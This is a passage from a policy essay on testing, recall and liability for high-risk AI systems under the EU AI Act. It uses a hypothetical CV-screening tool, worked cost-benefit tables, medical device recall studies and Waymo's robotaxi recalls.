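Much of the gap comes from the quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control its work. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller says that the €400,000 includes setting one up, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that they had left it out because most companies making AI already have one, and that including it would be "misleading". Each position can be right for some companies. A medical device maker that already has a quality system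 pays little extra, whereas a start-up pays for a whole new one and, with a single product, cannot spread the cost as a firm with ten products can.

CEPS (2021) also called Mueller's figure for small firms too high. It objected that Mueller had treated whole sectors as high-risk, although the Act covers only particular uses within them. That objection undermines the €31 billion total more than the estimated cost for any one firm, because a company that sells a CV-screening tool is in the high-risk group however small that group is.

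The Commission estimated that compliance would cost 34% more without standards, or an extra €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU. It based this on a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early, which drew only 44 responses. The 34% average also seems to include, as zeros, everyone who could not give a figure, about 40% of those who answered the question. Excluding these respondents would raise the average to about 57%. The Commission acknowledged that "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs existed, because most of the Act did not apply yet.

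None of these figures gives the cost of testing a tool together with its users, so the company has to estimate it. Suppose a recruiter spends five minutes on each CV and costs €40 an hour, the labour rate the Commission used when it estimated the cost of registering a system. Having three recruiters label the 1,000 held-out applications would take 250 hours and cost €10,000. The experiment in which 90 recruiters each read 40 CVs would take 300 hours and cost €12,000. The recruiters' time for both tests would therefore cost only €22,000, though the company must also pay engineers and someone to run the study.

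### Why rare harms are expensive to rule out

A modest budget is enough to test for common problems. The bias against career breaks affects 2% of applicants, so if the company checks 150 applications at random, there is about a 95% chance that at least one comes from an affected applicant.

Rare problems need far more cases. Suppose the company checks n applications and finds no harm in any of them. That does not prove that the rate of harm is zero, since a small sample can easily miss something rare. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

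(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn must be about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

With 1,000 clean cases, the company can say only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean cases. Labelling them would cost €300,000 at the same cost per CV as before. If testing finds one harmful case, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases tested, and the company needs roughly 47,000 cases to support the same claim.

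Testing for harm to a small group requires a much larger random sample. Suppose 5% of applicants have a foreign qualification, and the company wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them suffer harm. It still needs 30,000 cases without harm from that group. To get them from a random sample, it would need 600,000 applications, which is as many as all 50 employers receive in six years.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the tool will process in use. The experiment with 90 recruiters produces 3,600 decisions, but they all concern the same 40 CVs, so it provides little evidence about rare kinds of CV. Because each new language model needs its own audit, the company cannot add up clean cases from different models.

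Testing with paired CVs is a cheaper way to find a rare fault that somebody already suspects. If a CV-screening tool misreads foreign qualifications, 50 pairs will probably reveal it, but they cannot show how often the fault affects real applicants.

### What a test is worth

The value of a test is how much it improves the expected result of the best decision a company can make. Even an accurate test has no value if none of its possible results would change the decision.

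Suppose there is a 10% chance that the CV tool has a serious defect. Launching a defective tool causes a net loss to society of €5 million, and launching a sound one brings a gain of €0.4 million. Without a test, the expected value of launching is:

0.9 × €0.4m − 0.1 × €5m = −€0.14m

It is better to shelve the tool, which is worth zero. But nine times out of ten, that throws away a sound product.

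Now suppose the company can buy a test that catches 80% of defective tools and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. The company launches the tool if it passes and shelves it if it fails.

| What happens | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A sound tool passes | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | Launch, gain of €0.4m |
| A sound tool fails | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | Shelved, zero |
| A defective tool passes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% | Launch, loss of €5m |
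| A defective tool fails | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | Shelved, zero |

The expected value is now 0.81 × €0.4m − 0.02 × €5m = €0.224m. The best decision without the test was worth zero, so society should pay at most €224,000 for the test. A perfect test would be worth €360,000, because every sound tool would pass and every defective one would fail.

The two tests that cost €22,000 in recruiters' time would clearly be worth running if together they were this accurate. The €300,000 study of rare harm is harder to justify. If a defect that costs 700 parents an interview in a year does €5 million of damage, each lost interview accounts for about €7,000. At the same rate, a harm that affects 1 applicant in 10,000, or ten people a year, would do about €70,000 of damage a year, and the study would cost several times that. The study would be much easier to justify for a medical device if each of those ten people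 died.

The value of the test also depends on how likely a defect is in the first place:

| Chance of a defect | Best decision without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch | €400 |
| 5% | Launch | €162,000 |
| 10% | Shelve | €224,000 |
| 30% | Shelve | Zero |

If the chance of a defect is 1%, the test finds so few defects that the sound tools it wrongly fails cancel out nearly all of its benefit. If the chance is 30%, even a tool that passes has almost a 9% chance of being defective. That is too high, so the company shouldn't launch the tool whether it passes or fails, and would need a more accurate test or a better tool. But the company has to estimate the chance of a defect before testing. If it is sure of its product, it will put the chance at 1% and conclude that it need not test, even though that confidence is one of the things a test should check.

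Delay also lowers the value of the test. Suppose the gains and losses build up evenly over one year, after which a new version replaces the tool. If the test takes three months, the company loses a quarter of the year, and the test's value falls by €56,000, from €224,000 to €168,000. That loss is more than twice the cost of the recruiters' time. A company can reduce it by testing while it is still building the tool, but has less control over other delays. The Commission warned in 2025 that late appointments of outside assessors could hold products back or force companies to look for an assessor in another country.

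### When the developer bears only part of the loss

The calculation so far counts everyone's gains and losses, but the developer's own is different because most of the €5 million loss falls on applicants. Suppose the developer keeps the whole gain from a sound tool but bears only 20% (€1 million) of the loss from a defective one. Launching without a test is then worth 0.9 × €0.4m − 0.1 × €1m = €0.26m to the developer. With the test, the figure is 0.81 × €0.4m − 0.02 × €1m = €0.304m.

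The developer gains only €44,000 from a test that is worth €224,000 to society. If the test costs €100,000, a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it and launch a tool that society would be better off without, even if the developer is not reckless and has judged the risk correctly.

The developer would pay €100,000 for the test only if it bore at least 34% of the loss. If it bore less than 9%, it would not run the test even for free, because it would lose more by withholding sound tools that wrongly failed the test than by launching defective ones. A law that only required such a developer to test would achieve nothing, because the developer would want to launch even after a bad result. The law would also have to stop it from launching after a bad result, or make it bear more of the loss. How much of the loss liability shifts to the developer depends partly on how a court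 interprets the test record.

### A model of testing, approval and withdrawal

Companies test a product, look at the results and test again, and they can withdraw the product if bad news arrives later. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018; published in *Management Science* in 2022) uses a mathematical model of this process to compare ways of regulating it.

In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Before launch, the company pays for tests and everyone sees the results. After launch, evidence arrives at no direct cost, possibly faster or slower than before launch, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. The next decision depends only on the current probability that the product is good.

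The ideal policy consists of a launch threshold, a withdrawal threshold and a threshold for giving up. For the CV tool, society might want the company to keep testing until it is 95% sure that the tool is good, and then launch it. If the probability falls to 40% during testing, the company should abandon the tool. If it falls to 70% after launch, the company should withdraw it. (These percentages are invented, but in the model the withdrawal threshold never lies above the launch threshold or below the one for giving up.)

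An unregulated company would launch immediately and never withdraw, assuming it earns the same amount whether the product is good or bad because customers can't tell the difference. This assumption is strong for many products, but it fits the CV tool fairly well, since an employer sees the people on its shortlist and has no easy way to notice the parents missing from it.

Henry and colleagues compare three remedies:

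- Under liability, the company pays damages for as long as a bad product stays on the market.
- Under withdrawal regulation, an authority orders the product off the market when the evidence becomes bad enough.
- Under authorisation, an authority controls both launch and withdrawal, but the company still decides how long to keep testing.

The best level of liability depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people who do not pay the company for it. If the company captures all the benefit, liability for the full harm leads it to the ideal decisions, because its own gains and losses then match society's. Vaccines, by contrast, also protect people who never bought one, so full liability would make the company give up on promising products too early. The best level of liability is then lower than the harm, but even at that level the company gives up on some products too soon and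 launches others too soon.

Withdrawal orders affect companies differently from damages, even if both remove the product at the same point. A company that faces only a withdrawal order keeps what it earned before the order, so it has more reason to keep testing a doubtful product instead of abandoning it than it would under liability for damages. If testing is cheap, it also launches earlier than it would under liability.

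Authorisation works better than liability alone when the benefits to others are large, and worse when they are small. When these benefits are small, an authority that can combine all the tools should do so, setting the launch and withdrawal thresholds at their ideal levels and using liability to stop companies from testing hopeless products repeatedly until one passes by chance. When the benefits are large, it should drop liability and make both thresholds more lenient than the ideal, so that companies do not abandon useful products.

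Most of the benefit of a CV tool goes to employers, who pay for it, so the model seems to support combining liability with strict approval. The AI Act does not provide strict approval, because the company assesses its own tool.

The model is less useful where its assumptions fail. It assumes that test results are public, which Henry and colleagues justify by noting that drug companies must reveal clinical trial results. But a software company can usually keep a bad result to itself. The basic model also assumes that withdrawal costs nothing and ends the harm at once. The model can help a legislator choose between tools, but it contains no data on AI, so the company can't use it to work out how many CVs to check.

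They also compare their results with existing regulation, and find that authorities tend to be lenient where they approve products at all. Their main example is aviation. The Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification, and US auditors found that one aircraft manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. These findings fit the model but don't show that the leniency was wise. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, and an authority may also be lenient because it has too few engineers or listens too much to the industry.

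### When limited release beats longer testing

If the company keeps collecting evidence after launch, it might learn more by selling the tool to a few employers than by testing it in the laboratory for another three months. Live use reveals problems that nobody thought to test for, and it provides more cases than any laboratory could test. The 50 employers together receive 30,000 applications in less than four months, although someone still has to check them for harm.

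Suppose the company has not yet tested the tool and compares two plans. It could spend three months on testing and then sell to all 50 employers. Or it could sell to five employers for three months, watch what happens, and then sell to the rest. Assume that either method catches 80% of defective tools and wrongly stops 10% of sound ones, and that gains and losses build up evenly with time and the number of employers. The expected values over one year, before paying for the tests, are in the first column of figures:

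| Plan | Harm builds up evenly and is easy to see | Live use reveals only 20% of defects | €2m of the loss is immediate and permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for three months, then sell to all 50 | €168,000 | €168,000 | €158,000 |
| Sell to five for three months, then to all 50 | €164,500 | −€60,500 | −€500 |

The two plans are almost equal when the harm is gradual and visible. If the tests cost €50,000, limited release is clearly better. During the three-month limited release, a defective tool does only one-fortieth of the damage it would do in a year of full release, because it reaches a tenth of the applicants for a quarter of the year.

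The second column of figures is more realistic for hiring, because few rejected applicants will complain and the five employers may report no problems. If live use reveals only 20% of defects, most defective tools go on to all 50 employers, and the plan loses money on average. A company that wants to learn from a limited release therefore has to look for harm rather than wait for complaints, for example by having a panel read a sample of the rejected CVs.

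The last column shows why irreversible harm changes the answer. Suppose the defect lets outsiders extract health details from the CVs used to train the tool, and somebody copies them in the first week. The company can withdraw the tool but cannot make those details private again. A limited release would not reduce this loss, because one employer is enough to cause it. Testing first is then clearly better, even if it costs €50,000.

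Lost interviews fall in between. Stopping the tool in April protects everyone who applies in May, but it doesn't help a parent who lost an interview in March. For a system that decides who gets emergency care, even a few people harmed before the company stops it would be too many, so the company should learn as much as it can from tests that don't involve patients.

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models an authority that learns more about an activity's harm only after the activity has begun, when undoing it is costly. Ottaviani and Wickelgren work out when the authority should commit in advance not to reconsider its approval. Mergers are a natural example, since companies are hard to separate once they have combined their staff and factories. Switching off software is usually easier than undoing a merger, which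 favours a later review. But an employer that has dismissed its screening staff and built its hiring around the CV tool may find it almost as hard to go back.

The company can combine the plans by testing first for the harms that would be immediate, permanent or hard to see, then releasing the tool to a few employers to look for the rest.

### Should rights enter the sum at all?

Many people would object to all of these calculations because the €0.4 million goes to the company and its customers, while the €5 million falls on people who never agreed to the risk. A positive total means that the winners gain more than the losers lose, but the winners may never compensate them. Discrimination is also illegal, even when it is profitable.

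The calculation is also easy to manipulate by changing the value assigned to a lost interview, which is about €7,000 here. At €2,000, the loss from a defective tool falls to €1.4 million, and the expected value of launching without a test rises from −€140,000 to €220,000. No experiment can show which figure is right. If the company bases the figure on lost wages, it will also spend less on protecting applicants for cleaning jobs than on protecting applicants for management jobs, although both have the same right not to suffer discrimination.

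The Commission faced a similar choice when it proposed to delay the Act's high-risk requirements. It estimated how much companies would save but put no figure on the delayed protection of rights. It argued that applying the rules on time might be unfeasible or extremely costly, which would restrict the freedom to conduct a business, and concluded that the delay "appears proportionate". Consumer groups and others had warned that slowing down could discourage companies from investing in compliance. The Commission avoided putting a price on rights, but its conclusion is harder to check than a calculation because readers cannot see how much weight it gave each side.

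*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes a more structured approach based on proportionality, the principle that a legal burden should not exceed what its aim requires. It borrows a test from safety regulation called ALARP, which stands for "as low as reasonably practicable" and sorts risks into three bands:

- Intolerable risks, which no benefit can justify. In the AI Act, these are the banned practices.
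- Risks that society tolerates only if the provider has made them as low as reasonably practicable. High-risk systems belong here.
- Broadly acceptable risks, which need little or no regulation. Most AI falls into this band.

In the middle band, the provider has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose the company could make recruiters read more CVs by hiding the order of the top thirty names. The change would cost €20,000 and prevent harm that the company values at €15,000. Under an ordinary comparison the company would reject the change, but under ALARP it should make it, because €20,000 is not grossly more than €15,000. It could refuse a change that cost €2 million and prevented the same harm. If the risk remains unacceptable after every state-of-the-art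 measure, the company should not launch the tool, however much it would earn.

This protects applicants more than the plain sum does, but someone still has to value the harm, at least roughly, and judge what counts as "grossly" disproportionate. The approach is also an interpretation of the Act. Article 9 requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and that wording does not mention cost. A court might therefore expect a provider to make an expensive change that ALARP would excuse.

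A company can respect the objection and still use arithmetic if it first sets a limit on risk, then calculates how to meet that limit rather than whether protecting applicants is worth the money. Suppose it decides, or an authority tells it, that a tool may go on sale only if the chance of a serious defect is below 1%. Of every 83 tools that pass the first test, 2 are still defective, a 2.4% chance. A second test of the same accuracy, with different blind spots, would reduce this to about 0.5%. The second test adds only €47,600 to the expected value, so if it costs €60,000, a company weighing only costs and benefits would skip it. Under the limit, the company has to run it or find a cheaper test that also brings the risk below 1%.

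## When is an AI system recalled, and does testing prevent it?

After the CV tool in the last example passes both tests, there is still about a 1 in 200 chance that it has a serious defect. If the defect is discovered once employers are using the tool, the company has to repair or recall the tool.

The AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal stops further supply, so the company would no longer sell the tool. Recall applies to the tools that employers already have. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines a recall as any measure that aims to return the system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use.

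### What sets off a recall

The main duties are in *Article 20*, *Article 73* and *Article 79* of the Act, as published by the European Commission. *Article 83* adds a power to act on missing paperwork.

| What happens | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider has reason to think its system breaches the Act (Article 20) | The provider | Immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and tell the deployers |
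| A serious incident occurs (Article 73) | The provider | Report it, normally within 15 days of learning of it, then investigate and correct the cause |
| An authority evaluates a system it suspects of being dangerous and finds a breach (Article 79) | Whoever the authority orders to act, usually the provider | Repair, withdraw or recall the system by the authority's deadline, at most 15 working days away |
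| The response to that order is inadequate (Article 79) | The authority | Restrict or ban the system in its own country, withdraw it or recall it |
| The provider still has not supplied paperwork such as the declaration of conformity (Article 83) | The authority | Restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system |

Article 20 applies even if the system has not hurt anyone. The provider chooses the "appropriate" remedy, and a provider that can repair its product will rarely choose to recall it. Meeting every requirement of the Act doesn't guarantee that a system can stay on sale, because Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* covers compliant systems that are still dangerous.

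Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious damage to health, property, the environment or critical infrastructure. Most of the parents the CV tool marks down for career breaks are probably women, so if the penalty amounted to sex discrimination, the company would have to report it. The deadline drops to ten days for a death, and to two days for a serious infrastructure failure or a "widespread infringement", which can mean the same unlawful practice in three member states at once. Discrimination by a hiring tool with customers across Europe could easily qualify.

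The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns. In hiring, authorities may never get that warning, because the 15-day reporting period starts when the provider or the employer learns of the incident. Neither learns anything from a parent who gets a standard rejection email and applies elsewhere.

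The rules also start at different times. The duty to correct or recall a system will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. Articles 73 and 79 apply from 2 August 2026, according to the same site. But until the high-risk requirements apply, an authority that evaluates a CV tool will find few requirements the tool could have breached.

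The exemption for systems already on sale could discourage companies from fixing them. Retraining the model to remove the penalty for career breaks might count as a significant design change, which would require the company to meet all the requirements it had avoided.

### Recalling software that runs on a server

The invented tool runs on the company's servers, and recruiters use it through a web browser, so employers have nothing to send back. The company could recall it in a few minutes by blocking employers' access. This would leave a recruiter with 300 applications and no ranking, so employers would probably press the company to keep the tool running and change the model behind it. Under the Act's definitions, that change is a corrective action and not a recall, so anyone who judged the safety of AI products by counting EU recalls would miss it.

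Quick repairs can also destroy evidence. If the company replaced the faulty model right after the first complaint, investigators might never find out how it had scored past applicants. Article 73 therefore requires a provider investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

### What medical device recalls show

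The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a public database of medical device recalls, but there is no comparable record for hiring software. Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which does not require companies to test them on new patients first.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the database for recalls of 950 AI devices. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Companies began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate an earlier study reported for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

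Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those validated on existing data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial, which follows new patients.

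It is tempting to conclude that testing prevents recalls, but there are several other explanations:

- Companies that test thoroughly may also design and manufacture more carefully. The tests would then be a sign of a good company and not the cause of its good record.
- Some companies may have tested their devices without publishing the results. The study could only count validation that appeared in the FDA's public summaries.
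- A device in thousands of hospitals gives users more chances to notice a fault than one in ten hospitals. This might partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may also play a part.
- The study left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. A company that repaired its faults quietly would look safer than one that reported them.

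Physical and biochemical hazards, which a clinical test of the AI might never reveal, accounted for 27 of the recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's figures.

A June 2026 follow-up by Ren, Zheng and colleagues, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found weaker evidence for the link. It tracked 903 devices, and companies had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after approval.

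| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices, the evidence for testing was weaker than the raw figures suggest. Devices with no information had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a large effect, a small one or none. The researchers still report an increased likelihood of recall in their abstract, because they counted an 80% probability of a higher risk as sufficient evidence. For a typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, their model predicts a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, but the uncertainty around each figure is much larger than the gap between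 them.

Hardware seems to matter more. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. The lower rate is weak reassurance for a company selling a CV tool, because a fault in equipment is probably easier to notice than a wrong score.

If the whole raw difference were due to testing, then testing the 398 devices without a known study would have lowered their recall rate to that of the other devices. About ten of them would have been recalled instead of 30. Testing would then have kept 20 of the 43 recalled devices from being recalled, but not the other 23.

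Among the recalled devices, users and manufacturers most often reported problems with how the device was used, such as staff not using the software as the manufacturer expected. Ren and colleagues found such reports for 31 devices, 12 of which had been recalled. The reports can't be treated as advance warnings, because a report and a recall may describe the same event. Still, they suggest that a company could validate its model carefully and miss a common reason for recalls. To find these problems, it would have to test the device with the people who use it.

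### Waymo's recalls

Individual faults are easier to see at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because it has to describe them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In the United States, a software update can count as a recall even when the company owns all the cars and none goes back to a workshop.

| Recall | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
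| December 2025 | Cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing | Software update, already finished in November |
| May 2026 | A car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in | Restrictions on fast roads with a risk of flooding, while Waymo worked on a permanent fix |
| June 2026 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | A ban on freeway driving, then a software update |
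| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | A new ban on freeway driving, with no permanent fix yet |
| November 2026 | Cars responded badly to people directing traffic by hand | Software update, already finished |

The school-bus repair does not seem to have worked well. Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made the update. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

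Waymo's cars also kept entering closed freeway lanes after software updates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven that drove between cones into lanes with active construction near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company halted freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 cars.

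Tests before launch could probably have revealed most of these faults, because school buses, floods and roadworks are all foreseeable. But a school bus test would have had to continue after the car stopped, because the fault lay in what the cars did next. On freeways, one cause was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Testing its responses to cones and to other hazards separately might not have revealed this.

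Ordinary test driving would have been an inefficient way to find such faults. A fleet of more than 4,000 cars had eleven known closed-lane incidents in about six weeks, so a few dozen test cars could have driven for months without one. Engineers could have recreated the situation as often as they wanted at a staged roadworks site. The repairs needed the same staged testing, since both updates reached public roads before it was clear they worked.

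Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, though the recall over hand signals followed a collision. The company says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The recalls don't contradict this, because each concerns a particular fault rather than overall safety.

Repairing the cars remotely costs much less than bringing them to a garage. After the flood incident, Waymo imposed its restrictions on all 3,791 affected cars on the same day and had no outside owners to notify, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Lost business may cost more than the repairs. TTNews reported that Waymo temporarily suspended its service in San Antonio, where the flood incident happened. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* suggested that a long absence from freeways could drive away commuters who did not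 want slower trips.

### When repair is cheaper than testing

The cost of a recall affects how much a developer will spend on finding faults early. Suppose again that the CV tool has a 10% chance of a serious defect and that a test catches 80% of defects. The company plans to launch and would repair any defect it found, so the test saves it only the extra cost of a late repair. If repairing the tool after launch costs €1 million more than repairing it before, because the tool must go offline for months and employers want refunds, the test is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × €1m = €80,000 to the company. If the company can instead update the tool remotely for an extra €50,000, the test is worth only €4,000.

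Those figures assume that every defect comes to light after launch. If live use reveals only one defect in five, as in the earlier example of a limited release, the company expects to pay for far fewer late repairs:

| Additional cost of a late repair | Test's value if every defect comes to light | Test's value if one in five comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €80,000 | €16,000 |
| €50,000 | €4,000 | €800 |

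The recruiters' time for the two main tests would cost €22,000. Leaving compensation claims aside, it would be worth the company's while to pay that much only in the top left case. An expensive recall therefore encourages testing only if somebody is likely to discover the defect. If a cheap remote update can fix the defect, the company saves money by launching first and repairing later.

The applicants do worse, because if the company takes six months to notice the penalty for career breaks, about 350 parents will already have lost an interview at one of the 50 employers, and the update won't help them.

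A developer should have to show that a repair works before it resumes full service. This is better than making updates slow or expensive, because a faulty tool harms more people every day it stays in use, and a remote update can reach every customer at once. California's freeway ban did something similar. The software update was still cheap, but Waymo could not offer freeway trips if the update was ineffective, which gives it a stronger reason to test the next one properly. Under Article 79, an EU authority could similarly restrict the CV tool if its developer's first repair was inadequate.

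A repair can also introduce a new fault. After Amsterdam corrected the bias in its welfare model, the model showed bias in the opposite direction on live cases. The company should repeat the original tests on the retrained CV tool, including those for groups that the first version treated fairly.

### Reopening past decisions

In the formal model of withdrawal described earlier, taking a product off the market ends the harm at once. This holds for Waymo's cars, which can't enter closed freeway lanes once the company keeps them off the freeways, but it is often untrue for decisions about people. Switching off a hiring tool prevents further harm, but every rejection it has already influenced still stands.

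Article 20 of the Act, which covers recall, requires the provider to inform distributors and deployers, but doesn't mention the people the system has already affected. None of the remedies it lists, from repair to recall, includes reviewing their cases. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, might require an employer to reconsider those cases, but someone would first have to find the people affected.

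Identifying the applicants harmed by the CV tool would be hard even with perfect records. In one year, the tool wrongly marks down 2,000 qualified parents among 100,000 applicants. Recruiters interview 800 of them anyway and reject 1,200. Without the tool, they would have interviewed 1,500 and rejected 500. So 700 parents missed an interview because of the tool, but nobody can tell which 700 of the 1,200 they were. To reach all of them, the employers would have to contact all 1,200, including 500 who would have been rejected anyway.

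The employers might not have the records either. They would need each CV, its score, the version of the tool that produced the score and the recruiter's decision. An employer that deletes rejected applicants' CVs promptly, which is good practice for data protection, can't score them again. And once it has filled the post, it can only offer a parent an interview for the next vacancy, which is little help to somebody who has since moved away or taken a worse job.

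A welfare office can sometimes correct a wrong decision by paying a benefit late, but it can't undo an investigation that an applicant should never have faced. Amsterdam stopped its pilot of Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city could also have approved every wrongly flagged application in full, but those applicants would still have been investigated. It at least had a record of whom the model had flagged, because it was running a trial and measuring the errors.

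A company can rehearse for this before launch. It could pick 100 old applications at one employer, pretend that the tool had scored them wrongly, and ask the employer to find the applicants, reread their CVs and work out what it could still offer them. If the employer can trace only 60 of the 100, it should improve its records before it uses the tool.

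## Does liability make developers test more or avoid finding out?

So far, a defect in the CV tool has cost the company only repairs, refunds and lost sales. If the parents who missed an interview could also make it pay compensation, the company would have another reason to look for defects before launch. But a test leaves a record that a claimant's lawyer can ask to see. A company that expects to be sued might test more to find defects early, or it might test less to avoid creating evidence against itself.

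### When it pays to learn about a risk

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares how the two rules affect a company that does not yet know how dangerous its activity is. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell's finding that strict liability leads companies to collect as much information as society would want, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule.

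Suppose, for example, that the company will sell the CV tool in any case, and there is a 10% chance that the tool has a defect that would do €5 million of harm. A repair costs €800,000 and prevents €4 million of that harm. Without a test, the company would not pay for the repair, because it would spend €800,000 to prevent an average of only €400,000 of harm. With a perfect test, it can repair the tool only if it has the defect.

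| Who pays, and for what | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | €500,000 | €180,000 | €320,000 |
| The company, under strict liability | €500,000 | €180,000 | €320,000 |
| The company, under negligence judged by how dangerous the tool really was | €500,000 | €80,000 | €420,000 |
| The company, under negligence judged by what it knew | Zero | €80,000 | −€80,000 |

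Under strict liability, the company's costs are the same as society's, so it values the test correctly. If a court judges care by the actual danger, the company values the test too highly, because once it has made the repair, the court considers it careful enough and it doesn't pay for the remaining €1 million of harm, which the applicants still suffer. Bajtelsmit and Thistle attribute this point to a companion paper Kaplow and Shavell published the same year.

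If the court asks only what the company knew, not testing is the cheapest choice. A company that never tested didn't know it had a defect to repair, so it was not careless and owes nothing. A company that tested and found the defect has to pay €800,000 to repair it. The court can remove this advantage by also asking whether the company should have tested. Skipping a worthwhile test then counts as negligence, and the company again faces the €500,000.

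These results rest on the strong assumptions that the company cares only about its average costs, has no insurance and can pay whatever it owes, that courts make no mistakes, and that anyone the product harms can find out and prove it. The last assumption is the least realistic for hiring, where a rejected parent may not know that software screened their CV.

### Why compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

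*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that requiring companies to publish their test results may help buyers but can also lead companies to test less. In its model, each company makes a different product and can pay to learn how harmful it is. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers know this and are warier of companies that publish nothing, but they don't assume the worst, because some of those companies never tested.

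Some invented profits for the CV company show how the incentive changes:

| | Disclosure is voluntary | Disclosure is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if it doesn't test | €90,000 | €100,000 |
| Profit after a good result (75% chance) | €130,000 | €130,000 |
| Profit after a bad result (25% chance) | €90,000, because it keeps quiet | €30,000, because it must publish |
| Average profit if it tests | €120,000 | €105,000 |
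| Value of the test | €30,000 | €5,000 |

A company that doesn't test earns slightly more when disclosure is compulsory, because employers then know it isn't hiding a bad result. If the test costs €20,000, the company therefore runs it under voluntary disclosure but skips it under compulsory disclosure, and employers lose the good news they would have received three times out of four. But when a company does have a bad result, employers badly need to know, and compulsory disclosure requires the company to tell them. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on the cost of testing and how much buyers gain from each kind of news.

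The problem would disappear if the state could also dictate how much companies test. Polinsky and Shavell think that regulators know too little to do this well, and cite American bicycles as an example. Manufacturers must test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but don't have to test them with a heavier rider or check how long the cables last. The AI Act's duty to test is open to the same objection, because the provider chooses most of the tests.

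The model assumes that the buyer is the person the product might hurt. On that assumption, disclosure rules make no difference under strict liability, because buyers know they will be compensated and don't need to worry about the risk. But when an employer buys a CV tool, the harm falls on applicants, so the employer may not care much about a bad test result unless it could also be sued.
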